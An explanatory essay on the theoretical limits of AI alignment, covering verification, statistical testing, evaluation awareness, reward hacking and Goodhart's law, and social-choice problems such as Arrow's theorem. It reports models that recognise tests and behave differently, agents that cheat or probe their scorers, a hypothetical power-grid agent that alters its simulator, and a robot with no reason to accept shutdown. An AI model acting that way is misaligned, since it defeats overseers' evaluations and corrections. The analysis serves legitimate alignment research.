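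Her experiment has the same problem. She trained a network with two inputs and 32 ReLU units to output at least 0.5 whenever both inputs were between 0.5 and 1. She then applied interval bound propagation, a simple version of the bounding method that verification tools use. This method certified regions covering up to 49 per cent of that square of inputs, but reached no conclusion for regions covering 64 per cent or more. Agarwal says this confirms the trilemma. But 49 per cent of the square contains infinitely many inputs, and the method covered all of them without querying each one.

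The method failed on the larger regions because its bounds were too loose, not because it ran out of queries. With two inputs, 32 units divide the plane into at most 1 + 32 + 496 = 529 pieces, and an exact method could check each one. The property may not have held everywhere, since the network's accuracy on a grid of test points was 95 per cent.

For neural networks in general, the trilemma still follows from the first theorem if P and NP differ, subject to the limits of any worst-case result. The statistical barrier adds a further obstacle only for people who can't see the parameters. That includes most outside researchers, who can only send questions to a company's model over the internet.

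### Evidence from inside the system

The two rules in Arvan's example would be easy to tell apart if they were ordinary programs, because one would contain a line that checks the date. A comment under *Do Infinite Alternatives Make AI Alignment Impossible* gives the real case of Intel, which spent 475 million dollars on a recall in 1994 because its Pentium processor sometimes divided numbers incorrectly. Nobody can test a divider on every input, since two 64-bit numbers can form about 3 × 10³⁸ pairs. Intel turned to formal verification, which proves that a design is correct, and the comment says it has not needed another major recall for a design mistake since. The comment also mentions Rust, a programming language that checks code for certain memory errors before it runs.

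Both examples depend on a precise statement of what counts as correct and on a design that people can reason about. The commenter accepts that a method for aligning a superhuman AI system would be "a much taller order".

Developers have every parameter of their models, but they can't yet read the parameters the way a programmer reads code. Arvan's objection has some force here. If researchers label part of a network "honesty" because it becomes active in the conversations they tried, that part may do something else in other conversations. But the objection applies to the label, not to the parameters, which determine what the network will do with every input.

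Experts disagree about how far this research can go. Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, sees a "tantalizing possibility" of understanding AI systems' inner workings before they become overwhelmingly powerful. *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers, argues that years of effort have failed to provide insight into how AI behaves. It notes that Google DeepMind researchers gave lower priority to their leading method in March 2025.

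### Three million clean trials

People who can only test a system can still put a limit on how often it fails. Suppose it fails in a fraction p of situations, and testers draw n situations independently and at random. The probability that they see no failures is

(1 − p)ⁿ

A system that fails on average once in a million trials has about a 5 per cent chance of getting through 3 million trials without a failure, and a system that fails more often has a smaller chance. So if testers see no failures in 3 million trials, they can say with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below about one in a million. In general, after n trials without a failure, the upper limit on the failure rate at 95 per cent confidence is about 3/n.

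| Trials without a failure | Failure rate is below about (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 3 million | 1 in a million |
| 3 billion | 1 in a billion |

The 95 per cent confidence level means that testers who use this method will give a limit that is too low at most one time in twenty, not that this particular system has a 95 per cent probability of being safe.

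This calculation holds however strange the system's learned rule is. If the rule causes failures in more than one in a million of the situations that testers draw from, 3 million trials will probably include a failure. The calculation also works for Agarwal's threshold systems. A random input has a 2 per cent chance of falling between 0.04 and 0.06, so 149 random queries have a 95 per cent chance of distinguishing the two systems. She accepts that this kind of assurance remains possible.

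No number of clean trials can bring the limit down to zero, so random testing can't establish perfect alignment. The limit also applies only to the situations that testers sampled. If they drew 3 million questions from ordinary office work, they learned nothing about how the system would behave in charge of a power station.

Testers also have to recognise failures. Agarwal points out that they cannot measure the intended objective directly and have to score systems against a proxy, a measurable stand-in for it. A confident but false answer that fools the scorer counts as a success. She recommends that anyone making a safety claim state which inputs it covers, what error rate it allows and what falls outside it.

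### When a model can recognise a test

The limit carries over to real use only if the tested situations are a fair sample of the real ones, and any clue that a situation is a test makes the sample less fair. *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) describes a hypothetical agent that crosses a grid containing deadly lava. Testers try it on 1,000 layouts, all with visible guardrails. The agent takes the safe path when it sees many guardrails and a dangerous shortcut when it doesn't. It passes every test, so the formula gives a failure rate below 0.3 per cent. In real use only half of the layouts have guardrails, and the agent takes the shortcut in the rest.

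Santos-Grueiro proves that finite tests can't distinguish two models that behave identically in every test and differently elsewhere. That follows almost directly from his assumptions, and he says that he doesn't intend it as a universal impossibility result. He also derives a more informative limit. Let V be the largest possible difference between how often a model does something in tests and how often it does so in real use. Let I be the mutual information between what the model sees and whether it is in a test, which measures how much its surroundings reveal. Then

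V ≤ √(2I)

If the surroundings reveal nothing about whether the model is being tested, I is zero and the model must behave the same way in tests and real conversations. If I is 0.005, measured with natural logarithms, the rates of a behaviour in the two settings can differ by at most 10 percentage points, so a behaviour that never appears in tests could still appear in up to a tenth of real conversations.

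Current models can often tell tests from real use. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to classify 413 records of tests and 333 of real use, covering both ordinary chat and longer tasks such as programming. They used up to five questions chosen to suit each model. A model's score is the probability that it rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen piece of real use, so guessing would score 0.5. Scores ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6, and each company's newest model scored higher than its older ones.

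This shows that models can recognise tests when asked, but not that they do so unprompted or act on it. Writing style also influenced the results, since all the models tended to rate conversations involving Claude as more like real use.

Other studies looked for changes in behaviour. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* tested the model Qwen3-32B on FORTRESS, a set of prompts for safety evaluation. The model complied 24 to 46 percentage points more often when its written reasoning treated a prompt as a test of its ability to follow instructions than when it treated the prompt as a test of its boundaries. The researchers then inserted remarks about being tested into reasoning that hadn't mentioned a test. Ten of the 11 remarks shifted compliance in the direction they had predicted.

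Anthropic found a similar effect in Claude Sonnet 4.5 by changing the model's internal activity. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk from the research organisation FAR.AI, reports that suppressing features linked to "fake or suspicious content" made the model mention tests less often and misbehave more. Li and colleagues report that, during training, the share of cases in which this model said it was being tested rose from 20 to 80 per cent.

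The evidence is mixed, however. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a 2026 study by Knecht and colleagues, which found that reasoning models' statements that they are being tested have little effect on their behaviour. It also cites work suggesting that recognising a test and acting on that recognition are separate abilities. What models write is also an incomplete guide to whether they recognise a test. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that all six open models it studied distinguish tests from real use somewhere in their internal activity.

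Awareness of a test can also make a model look worse than it is. Li and colleagues note that a model might behave badly because it has realised its actions in a simulation have no consequences. In *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026), models told in their instructions that they were talking to real users still estimated a 15 to 55 per cent chance that they were being tested.

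Suspicion alone doesn't undermine the statistical limit, because a model that is equally suspicious in every conversation will behave the same way in tests and in real use. Clues that are more common in one than in the other do undermine it. Running more tests with the same clues doesn't help, because even three billion clean trials would only give a very precise estimate of how often the model fails when it can tell it is being tested.

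*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* reports that an outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model seemed to recognise the evaluation. Evidence from inside the model may help. The same paper describes a 2025 experiment in which Hua and colleagues trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test. They then got it to behave during a test as it did with real users by adjusting its internal activations.

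Another remedy is for a company to secretly pick real conversations at random and check them afterwards. The model then can't tell which conversations will be checked, and the 3/n limit applies to the period sampled. But this detects failures only after they have happened, and it can't cover a situation that has never arisen, such as the first time an AI system takes control of a power grid.

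## Must a strong optimiser drift from what its designers intended?

A system can follow its specified objective exactly and still betray the intended one. In 2016 Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, both then at OpenAI, described a program that had learned to play a boat-racing game. They had trained it to score points, expecting that it would have to finish the race to do so. Instead it drove in circles, hitting the same targets again and again, and got a high score without completing the course. The training had worked, because the program did what the score rewarded. (A system can also learn an objective that differs from the specified one, but that is a separate problem.)

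Researchers call it *reward hacking* when a system earns a high reward, the number that training tries to raise, without doing what its designers intended. Several theorems seem to show that any strong optimiser will do this unless its reward is perfect. If that were true, making a system more capable would make its behaviour worse, because it would get better at finding differences between the reward people wrote down and what they wanted.

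### Goodhart's law

The economist Charles Goodhart described a version of the problem in a 1975 paper on monetary policy. The usual wording of Goodhart's law, that when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure, comes from Marilyn Strathern's 1997 article on British universities. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of universities that rejected their best-qualified applicants to look more selective.

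David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguished four ways this happens, which *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) lists as regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. Suppose a university selects students by their exam marks. Some of the top scorers were lucky (regressional). Marks may track knowledge among ordinary candidates but not among those who have spent years on past papers (extremal). Lessons in exam technique raise marks without adding knowledge (causal), and some candidates cheat (adversarial).

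Luck alone doesn't make selection harmful. When an exam's pass mark rises, those who pass are luckier on average, but they usually also know more. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) distinguish a *weak* form of the law, in which optimising the measure further is useless, from a *strong* form, in which it does damage. Whether more optimisation is harmful therefore depends on how the measure differs from the intended goal.

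Recent systems still hack their rewards. *Better Call Reward* (2026) reports a small experiment with a legal-reasoning model. Training rewarded surface features of good legal writing and didn't penalise failing to commit to an answer. The trained model wrote more, used more citations and jargon, and avoided committing to an answer. On 84 test items, its proxy score rose but its correctness didn't. The paper also proves that the non-committal policy is optimal under such a reward, so a better optimiser would have reached the same policy sooner.

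Cheating can also make it hard to measure what a model can do. In June 2026 METR estimated the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which is the length of tasks, measured in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes half the time. The estimate ranged from 11.3 hours to more than 270, depending on how METR scored the runs in which the model cheated. In August METR reported that the agents behind the July attack on Hugging Face seemed to be mainly trying to find out how their evaluation's scorer worked.

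These cases show that reward hacking still happens in very capable systems, but not that it has to happen. Skalse and colleagues cite a 2022 study in which Pan and colleagues deliberately built faulty rewards for nine settings and found reward hacking in five.

### When the objective leaves something out

Suppose a region has ten units of water to divide between farms, which get x, and households, which get y. Assume that everyone agrees on the value of a division, which is

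ln x + ln y, with x + y = 10

The logarithm means that each extra unit of water adds less value than the one before, and leaving either the farms or the households with almost none is disastrous. The designers tell an AI system to maximise the farms' water but forget to mention households.

| Farms (x) | Households (y) | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 2.77 |
| 5 | 5 | 3.22 |
| 8 | 2 | 2.77 |
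| 9 | 1 | 2.20 |
| 9.99 | 0.01 | −2.30 |
| 9.9999 | 0.0001 | −6.91 |

If the farms start with 2 units, every increase in x up to 5 also increases the true value, so somebody watching the results would conclude that the proxy was a good objective. Beyond 5 the true value falls, and the last hundredth of a unit does more damage than all the earlier steps together.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) prove a general version of this in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. In their model, people care about several attributes of the world, and the proxy includes only some of them. More of any attribute is better, but limited resources force trade-offs. The theorem assumes that changing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or bad, and that at least one omitted attribute can fall low enough. Under these conditions, a robot that pushes the proxy towards its maximum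 will eventually bring the true value below any given level.

The proof starts with a level of true value, u. Among all the possible states worth at least u, one has the highest proxy score. Shifting a little in that state from an omitted attribute to one that the proxy counts raises the score, so the new state must be worth less than u. A robot that keeps raising the score therefore has to leave the states worth at least u, and the same argument works for every u.

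The water example meets these conditions if we take ln x and ln y as the two attributes. If the true value were x + y instead, it would stay at 10 however the system divided the water. If a law guaranteed households one unit, the system would stop at x = 9 and the true value would never fall below 2.20. The result needs scarcity, diminishing returns or a similar property, and an omitted attribute with no tolerable minimum.

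The theorem also assumes that the proxy stays incomplete. A system that maximised ln x + ln y would settle on 5 units of each, and stronger optimisation would only help it get there. The theorem therefore supports a construction claim about one method, which is to write down an incomplete objective, leave it unchanged and optimise it without limit. It doesn't support the existence claim.

In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018), Hadfield-Menell and Gillian Hadfield compare incomplete reward functions with incomplete contracts. Companies routinely sign contracts that don't cover every case, because thinking of all the cases costs too much or because they expect to learn more and renegotiate. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that perfect reward specification is "routinely not possible". This describes practice well, but it is an observation about cost and foresight, not a theorem.

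Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that there are ways for a robot to optimise an incomplete proxy without doing harm. One is to make the robot keep every attribute the proxy omits unchanged, so that any gain in the proxy is a real gain. If the farms have 3 units of water, households have 5 and 2 are unused, the robot can give the unused water to the farms without harming households. The difficulty is telling a robot to preserve attributes that nobody has listed.

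Designers can also avoid drift by correcting the proxy as the system runs. At x = 2 and y = 8, an extra unit for the farms is worth about four times as much as one for households, so the designers can safely ask for more x. At x = 5 the two are worth the same, and the designers can switch the system off. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that a person who keeps updating the proxy to cover whatever currently matters most can guarantee improvement, if the system doesn't waste resources, doesn't change the world faster than people can react and doesn't interfere with the corrections. If the system can waste resources, the guarantee fails, because it might pour away most of the households' water to gain one drop for the farms. The only safe instruction would then be to switch it off at once.

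### When two rewards rank behaviour differently

Skalse and colleagues ask the stricter question of when raising a proxy can *never* lower the true reward. They compare *policies*, which are rules that give the probability of each action in each situation. They call a proxy *hackable* if it ranks at least one pair of policies in the opposite order from the true reward.

One example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The true reward is one point for each clean room. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because it gives a higher score for cleaning the attic than for cleaning both other rooms. A proxy that counts only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, provided that the robot either cleans a room or doesn't.

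Allowing the robot to act at random changes this. Under the proxy that ignores the kitchen, a robot that cleans the attic nine days out of ten and otherwise does nothing scores 0.9 points a day, while one that cleans only the kitchen, every day, scores 0. Their true rewards are 0.9 and 1, so the order is reversed and the proxy is hackable.

Skalse and colleagues prove that this always happens when random policies are available. If two reward functions are unhackable over the set of all such policies, then either one of them gives every policy the same score, or both rank all policies identically. (Their abstract mentions only the case in which one is constant, but the theorem allows both. Doubling every reward, for instance, changes no rankings.)

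We can represent each policy as a point whose coordinates are how often it takes each action in each situation. A reward function corresponds to a direction in this space, and policies further along that direction earn more reward. If two reward functions point in different directions, some small step goes forwards along one and backwards along the other. So if the set of policies allows small steps in every direction, it contains two policies where one earns more under the first reward function and the other earns more under the second. The same is true among policies that are nearly optimal, or nearly free of randomness, because those sets also allow such steps.

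Drift isn't inevitable when the optimiser chooses from a finite set of policies. Skalse and colleagues prove that for any true reward and any such set, there is an unhackable proxy, meaning one that can't be improved at the true reward's expense, that neither ranks all the policies equally nor copies the true ranking. They find one by gradually turning the reward's direction until two policies tie, stopping before any pair swaps places. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) identified a small gap in this proof: the theorem fails if all the policies lie on one line. With only two policies, for example, a proxy can only rank them the same way as the true reward, the opposite way or equally, so none meets the theorem's conditions.

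A computer with finite memory has only finitely many policies, so strictly speaking the more hopeful theorem applies to it. This helps designers little, because the proxy that the theorem guarantees might differ from the true reward only by treating two policies out of a vast number as equal. Designers would need to know the true reward almost completely to find that proxy.

The more important limit on the result is that a reversed pair may not matter. Suppose the cleaning robot's true rewards for the attic, bedroom and kitchen are 1, 2 and 3, while its proxy gives 3, 2 and 1. The proxy is hackable, since it ranks the attic above the kitchen. But the best policy under either reward is to clean all three rooms, so a robot that maximises the proxy does what people want. As with the water, the wrong ranking leads to a wrong choice when there is scarcity. If the robot has time for only two rooms,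 it will clean the attic and the bedroom, for a true reward of 3 instead of 5.

Skalse and colleagues accept that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking". Under their definition, a dishwashing robot's reward is hackable because the robot would earn less by solving climate change, which it is unlikely to do while learning to wash dishes. They also note a 2018 result by Jan Leike and colleagues that, for any desired behaviour, there is a reward function that makes it optimal. So the theorem shows that people can't treat an imperfect reward as a safe specification, but it doesn't show whether a strong optimiser will go wrong.

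Cassidy Laidlaw, Shivam Singhal and Anca Dragan object in *Correlated Proxies* (2024) that Skalse's standard is too restrictive to pick out reasonable proxies. Allowing small mistakes makes a large difference. Suppose an agent plans 100 steps ahead, each step is worth between 0 and 1 point, and a proxy never misjudges the reward for a step by more than 0.001. The proxy can then misjudge a whole policy by at most 0.1 points, so an agent that maximises the proxy loses at most 0.2 points of true reward out of a possible 100.

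Errors in an agent's model of the world are harder to tolerate. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* proves that even an agent with the right reward faces reversed pairs if its model of its actions' effects is slightly wrong. The paper also shows that, with rewards between 0 and 1 per step, the reversals are at most about δ × H², where H is the number of steps the agent effectively looks ahead and δ is the largest error in its probabilities for the next step. For δ = 0.001, the limit is 0.1 points out of 10 when the agent looks 10 steps ahead, but 10 points out of 100 when it looks 100 steps ahead. An agent that plans further ahead therefore needs a more accurate model to stay equally safe.

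### Rare but enormous errors

These limits assume that the proxy is nearly right everywhere. But a reward a network has learned from examples may be badly wrong in situations unlike those examples, and a strong optimiser may find those situations.

Many companies train language models by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, a *reward model* learns to predict their choices, and training pushes the language model towards answers that the reward model scores highly. To keep the language model from exploiting the reward model's mistakes, developers penalise it for moving too far from its starting point. They measure this distance by KL divergence, which is the logarithm of how many times more likely an answer is under the new model than under the old one, averaged over the new model's answers.

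Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) ask in *Catastrophic Goodhart* whether this penalty is enough. They write the reward as the true value of an answer plus an error. The result depends on how quickly large errors become rare. An error is *heavy-tailed* if its chance of exceeding t falls more slowly than any exponential as t grows, and *light-tailed* otherwise.

A new model could behave like the old one except for a few rare answers with enormous errors. The table gives its KL divergence from the old model in two cases. In both, the rare answers add about 10 points or more to the average reward.

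| Chance that the old model's error exceeds t | One answer in 1,000 has an error above 10,000 | One answer in a million has an error above 10 million |
|---|---|---|
| 1/t³ (heavy-tailed) | 0.02 | 0.00003 |
| e⁻ᵗ (light-tailed) | 10 | 10 |

With heavy tails, the new model can get its 10 extra points while staying almost indistinguishable from the old one. The penalty for distance is then almost zero, and the answers people see are hardly any better, because nearly all of them are the same as before. Kwa and colleagues prove that whenever the reward is heavy-tailed under the old model, a policy can reach any average reward, however high, while staying arbitrarily close to the old model. Unless the true value is also heavy-tailed, such policies are no more useful than the old model.

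This shows that bad policies exist, but not that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that reward and distance would both grow under an ordinary penalty, and then the true value might grow too. Designers can also rule out the problem by capping the reward, but a cap may introduce a new error. A program that trades shares needs to account for rare, enormous losses, and a capped reward would train it to ignore them.

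Suppose instead that the errors are light-tailed and independent of the true value, and that the true value has no upper limit. Kwa and colleagues prove that the true value of the best policy then grows without bound as the penalty weakens. If value and error follow the same bell curve, for example, true value makes up half of any unusually high score on average. Under these conditions, a stronger optimiser serves its designers better, even though the reward is wrong about almost every answer.

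The weak point is the assumption that the reward model's errors are independent of an answer's true value. Kwa and colleagues give a case in which the errors are light-tailed but affect only middling answers. The highest scores then go to middling answers that the reward model badly overrates, and the true value stops improving. They calculate that it returns to the average, but it actually levels off at the top of the middling range, because answers there need the smallest error to reach a given score. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) drops the independence assumption in general and finds that light-tailed errors can also produce the strong, harmful form of the law.

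Kwa and colleagues measured the scores of two open reward models on tens of thousands of texts. The score distributions mostly looked light-tailed, although one test was ambiguous. They also searched for texts that would fool one of the models. Producing the best of these one per cent of the time would raise the average reward by only about 0.02 points, at a KL divergence of more than 13. Yet Leo Gao and colleagues had found in 2023 that training hard against small reward models eventually makes answers worse. Kwa and colleagues suspect that errors and true value depend on each other in practice. If they're right, the KL penalty can't fully explain why RLHF has worked as well as it has.

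### How much would designers have to say?

A complete objective would avoid all these problems, so it matters how much information one would contain. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) give a lower limit in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*. They consider objectives that are fixed in advance and judge only outcomes, not the actions that led to them. Their result is

information needed ≥ D / a

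Here a is the highest probability, averaged over the environments the agent might face, with which a capable agent could bring about any one outcome. D grows as safe outcomes become rarer and as the designers demand more safety. If one attainable outcome in a hundred is safe and the designers want a safe outcome 90 per cent of the time, D is about 5.5 bits. If a is one in a billion, the objective must then contain 5.5 billion bits of information about what people want, or roughly 700 megabytes. D is divided by a because the designers don't know beforehand which outcomes will be attainable, so the objective has to include information about a great many of them.

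Marklund and colleagues suggest that, for a realistic agent that writes software, specifying one safe outcome might take terabytes, and the plan might need millions or billions of outcomes. They imagine such an agent running a power grid, rewarded for reducing outages and passing simulated tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds, then alters the simulator so that its code still passes. In their model, catastrophe results from this kind of competence, and an agent that acted at random would be safe.

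The proof assumes that people's judgements of different outcomes are independent, so that learning that one outcome is terrible reveals nothing about any other. Human values don't fit this assumption, since anyone who knows that people don't want to be poisoned can rule out an immense number of outcomes at once. Marklund and colleagues extend the theorem to clusters of similar outcomes, with independence only between clusters, and argue that the requirement stays just as large if the outcomes in a cluster are all attainable or all unattainable together. That condition may be plausible for small clusters, but not for one as broad as "nobody is poisoned", because a capable agent can almost always find some way of achieving it. The division by a then makes little difference.

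Marklund and colleagues also prove what they call "Goldilocks' Law". However tight the limit on how much information an objective can contain, some objective within that limit will improve on the starting point if the agent optimises it only gently, provided that some equally simple policies turn out better than others. For example, if the water system had stopped at x = 5, it would have produced the best possible division, even though its proxy ignored households altogether.

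Knowing when to stop optimising is harder. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) argues that nobody can locate the breaking point in advance for general-purpose AI, so developers need a principled limit on optimisation. In the water example, finding the right stopping point requires knowing what households need, which the proxy leaves out. A cautious limit might stop well short of x = 5 and lose part of the benefit. Marklund and colleagues accept that constraining an agent's capabilities also limits what it can achieve, and suggest letting it keep learning people's preferences while it works.

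### An agent that is unsure of its objective

Stuart Russell, Hadfield-Menell and their colleagues have developed that idea into a way of building AI systems in which the machine never treats a written objective as final. Under *inverse reward design*, the machine treats the reward as evidence of what the designers wanted, given the situations they had in mind when they wrote it. In an *assistance game*, a person knows the objective and the machine has to learn it while acting on the person's behalf. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) describes a related method that trains a system against a set of plausible proxies instead of one.

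The "off-switch game" shows why a machine that is uncertain about its user's interests might accept correction. Suppose a robot has a plan that is equally likely to gain its user 20 points or lose them 10. Going ahead is worth 5 points on average, and switching itself off is worth nothing. If the robot asks first, and the user approves good plans and stops bad ones, the average rises to 10. A robot that aims for the best result for its user therefore has a reason to ask and to leave the off switch alone.

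The robot's reason to ask permission depends on the user's judgement. If the user wrongly approves or rejects plans more than a third of the time, asking is worth less than 5 points and the robot does better by going ahead without it. The reason also weakens as the robot learns, because asking gains nothing once the robot is certain that a plan is good. A robot that had become certain of a wrong objective would therefore have no reason to let anybody stop it. The robot has to work out what people want from what they say and do, which always requires assumptions about the mistakes people make.

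The approach also fails if the robot starts by assigning zero probability to the true objective. Suppose the water system is certain that farms matter but assigns probability p to households mattering too. Maximising the average value then means maximising ln x + p ln y, which gives the farms 10/(1 + p) units. If p is 50 per cent, the true value is 3.10, close to the best possible 3.22. At 10 per cent it is 2.11, and at 1 per cent it is −0.02, far better than the result of unlimited optimisation of the original proxy. But if p is zero, the system takes all the water from households. Evidence from the people it is harming can't correct it, because under the ordinary rules of probability a possibility that starts at zero stays at zero.

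## Can one system be aligned with people who want different things?

A machine that is unsure of its objective can learn it from its user, as long as the user has a definite objective. When a system serves many people, there may be no such objective. The target claim is that no coherent objective represents what everyone concerned wants. If that is true, perfect alignment is impossible regardless of how the machine is built.

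Disagreement alone makes it impossible to satisfy everyone completely. If two people share an office and one wants it at exactly 18 degrees while the other wants 22, no thermostat setting will satisfy both. People who disagree usually hope for a fair compromise, and the theorems in this area are about whether one always exists.

### A vote that goes round in circles

Suppose a town with three residents asks an AI system to spend its budget surplus the way they want. The options are a library, road repairs and a tax cut.

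| Resident | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asha | Library | Roads | Tax cut |
| Ben | Roads | Tax cut | Library |
| Carla | Tax cut | Library | Roads |

Asha and Carla prefer the library to the roads, so the library wins that vote two to one. Asha and Ben prefer the roads to the tax cut, and Ben and Carla prefer the tax cut to the library, so those votes are also two to one. Whichever option the system chooses, there is another that two of the three residents prefer. The Marquis de Condorcet described this paradox in 1785, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) opens with the same pattern of preferences.

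Voting in rounds does produce a winner, but the winner depends on the order. If the residents first compare the library with the roads, the library wins and then loses to the tax cut. If they start with the roads and the tax cut, the roads win and then lose to the library. If they start with the tax cut and the library, the tax cut wins and then loses to the roads. Whoever sets the order can therefore choose the result, and in this town the AI system might set it.

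### Arrow's theorem

In 1951 Kenneth Arrow asked whether any other method would do better. He considered methods that take each person's ranking of the options and return one ranking for the group, and he set conditions that a reasonable method should meet:

- *Unrestricted domain*: it works for every possible combination of individual rankings.
- *Social ordering*: the result ranks all the options, perhaps with ties, and never forms a cycle.
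- *Weak Pareto*: if everyone prefers one option to another, so does the group.
- *Non-dictatorship*: there is no person whose preferences the group always adopts, whatever the others want.
- *Independence of irrelevant alternatives*: the group's ranking of two options depends only on how each person ranks those two.

Arrow proved that with three or more options, no method meets all five conditions. Majority voting on pairs, for example, meets every condition except social ordering.

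One proof, by John Geanakoplos, assumes the other four conditions and finds the dictator.

1. Suppose everyone ranks the roads either first or last. Then the group must also rank them first or last. If it put the library level with or above the roads, and the roads level with or above the tax cut, everyone could move the tax cut above the library while leaving the roads where they were. By independence, the group's comparisons with the roads would not change, so it would still put the library level with or above the tax cut. But everyone would now prefer the tax cut.
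2. Start with everyone ranking the roads last, so that the group does too. Then move the roads to the top of one person's ranking at a time. By the end the group ranks them first, so there is one person, Dana, whose change makes the roads jump from the bottom of the group's ranking to the top.
3. Now let Dana rank the library first, the roads second and the tax cut third. Everyone's choice between library and roads is the same as just before the jump, so the group prefers the library to the roads. Everyone's choice between roads and tax cut is the same as just after the jump, so the group prefers the roads to the tax cut. The group must then prefer the library to the tax cut, however the others rank those two. By the same reasoning with the two swapped, Dana always decides between them.
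4. Repeating the argument with the library or the tax cut in place of the roads gives one person who decides each remaining pair. That person must be Dana, because her change alone reversed the group's view of the roads.

The theorem shows that every method fails for some combination of preferences, much as every checker in Turing's proof gets some program wrong. It doesn't show that a particular group has no joint preference. If Asha, Ben and Carla all put the library first, the library is their joint first choice, and the system can build it.

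### Ways out and what they cost

Arrow considered only methods that use rankings. He thought it made no sense to add one person's utility to another's, so he saw no use for information about how strongly people felt. If we drop that restriction and let each resident score the options out of ten, the town's cycle can disappear.

| Resident | Library | Roads | Tax cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asha | 10 | 6 | 0 |
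| Ben | 0 | 10 | 2 |
| Carla | 9 | 0 | 10 |
| Total | 19 | 16 | 12 |

The library wins, but if one of Ben's points represents twice as much as one of Asha's or Carla's, his scores should count double, and the roads win with 26. Somebody has to decide how the residents' scales compare, and the residents have a reason to exaggerate. Training on human feedback often avoids this question by recording only which of two answers a person prefers, but that discards the information that could break the cycle.

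Another way out is available when people's preferences follow a pattern. If an office is choosing between 18, 20 and 22 degrees, each person probably has a favourite and likes other temperatures less the further they are from it. Duncan Black showed that majority voting doesn't cycle when preferences have a single peak like this, and that with an odd number of people the middle person's favourite wins. The preferences in the voting paradox don't have this shape, however the options are arranged along a line (Morreau 2025, *Notes to Arrow's Theorem*). The middle option could not be anyone's last choice, but each of the town's options is somebody's last choice. Single-peaked preferences can help in setting a thermostat, but a general assistant will meet many questions on which people's preferences don't follow such a pattern.

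Dropping independence of irrelevant alternatives allows methods such as the Borda count. With three options, it gives two points for each first place and one for each second place. In the town example, all three options tie. The Borda count also lets a losing option affect which of the others wins. Suppose three people rank the library above the roads and the roads above the tax cut, while two others rank the roads first, the tax cut second and the library last. The roads win by 7 points to the library's 6. Without the tax cut, which everyone ranks below the roads, the library wins by three votes to two. An AI system that drew up the list of options could change the result by adding one that had no chance of winning.

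Loosening the requirement of a full ranking helps less than it seems to. Allan Gibbard showed that if the group's strict preferences must be consistent but its ties need not be, every remaining method gives each member of some inner group a veto. An inner group of one is a dictator, and if the inner group is the whole town, the system treats two options as tied whenever residents disagree about them.

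Developers could also choose the dictator openly by aligning the system to a single user. Arrow's theorem doesn't rule this out, but the harm falls on everyone else. That harm may be small when an assistant helps someone with a private coding project, but it is large when the system controls a town's budget.

The last option is to align the system to a procedure. The town could tell it to carry out whatever the council lawfully decides, which is a coherent objective even if the residents' preferences form a cycle. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) argues for using voting theory to design such procedures. But every procedure that works from rankings breaks at least one of Arrow's conditions, and residents can disagree about the procedure as much as about the library.

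### One reward from many raters

Mishra (2023), in *AI Alignment and Social Choice*, applies Arrow's theorem to RLHF, which trains a single reward model on many people's judgements. In his example, 30 per cent of raters rank three answers in the order 1, 2, 3, while 45 per cent rank them 2, 3, 1 and 25 per cent rank them 3, 1, 2.

Answer 2 wins if the rule is that the answer with the most first choices wins. If answer 3 is eliminated because it has the fewest first choices, and its votes go to those raters' second choice, answer 1 wins with 55 per cent. (Mishra's text swaps these two results.) In head-to-head votes, answer 1 beats 2, answer 2 beats 3 and answer 3 beats 1. So two companies using different voting rules could collect identical feedback and train their models to prefer different answers. Mishra recommends that developers publish their voting rules so that outsiders can compare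 models fairly.

He draws a stronger conclusion from a 1970 theorem by Amartya Sen. Sen assumed that some choices are a person's own business, such as the colour of their walls. He proved that no method can always respect both unanimous preferences and the private choices of at least two people. His example is a single copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. A prudish man would most like nobody to read it, but would rather read it himself than let his less prudish neighbour enjoy it. The neighbour would most like the prude to read it, but would rather read it himself than have nobody read it. If each man decides about his own reading, "nobody reads it" beats "the prude reads it", and "the neighbour reads it" beats "nobody reads it". But both men prefer the prude reading it to the neighbour reading it, so the ranking forms a cycle in which every outcome loses to another.

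Mishra's example, about three statements on a political party, contains no such conflict. Both raters prefer the neutral statement to one of the two partisan ones. He lets one rater decide between the neutral statement and the other partisan one, and she chooses the latter. The system can give the statement she chose without breaking any of his rules.

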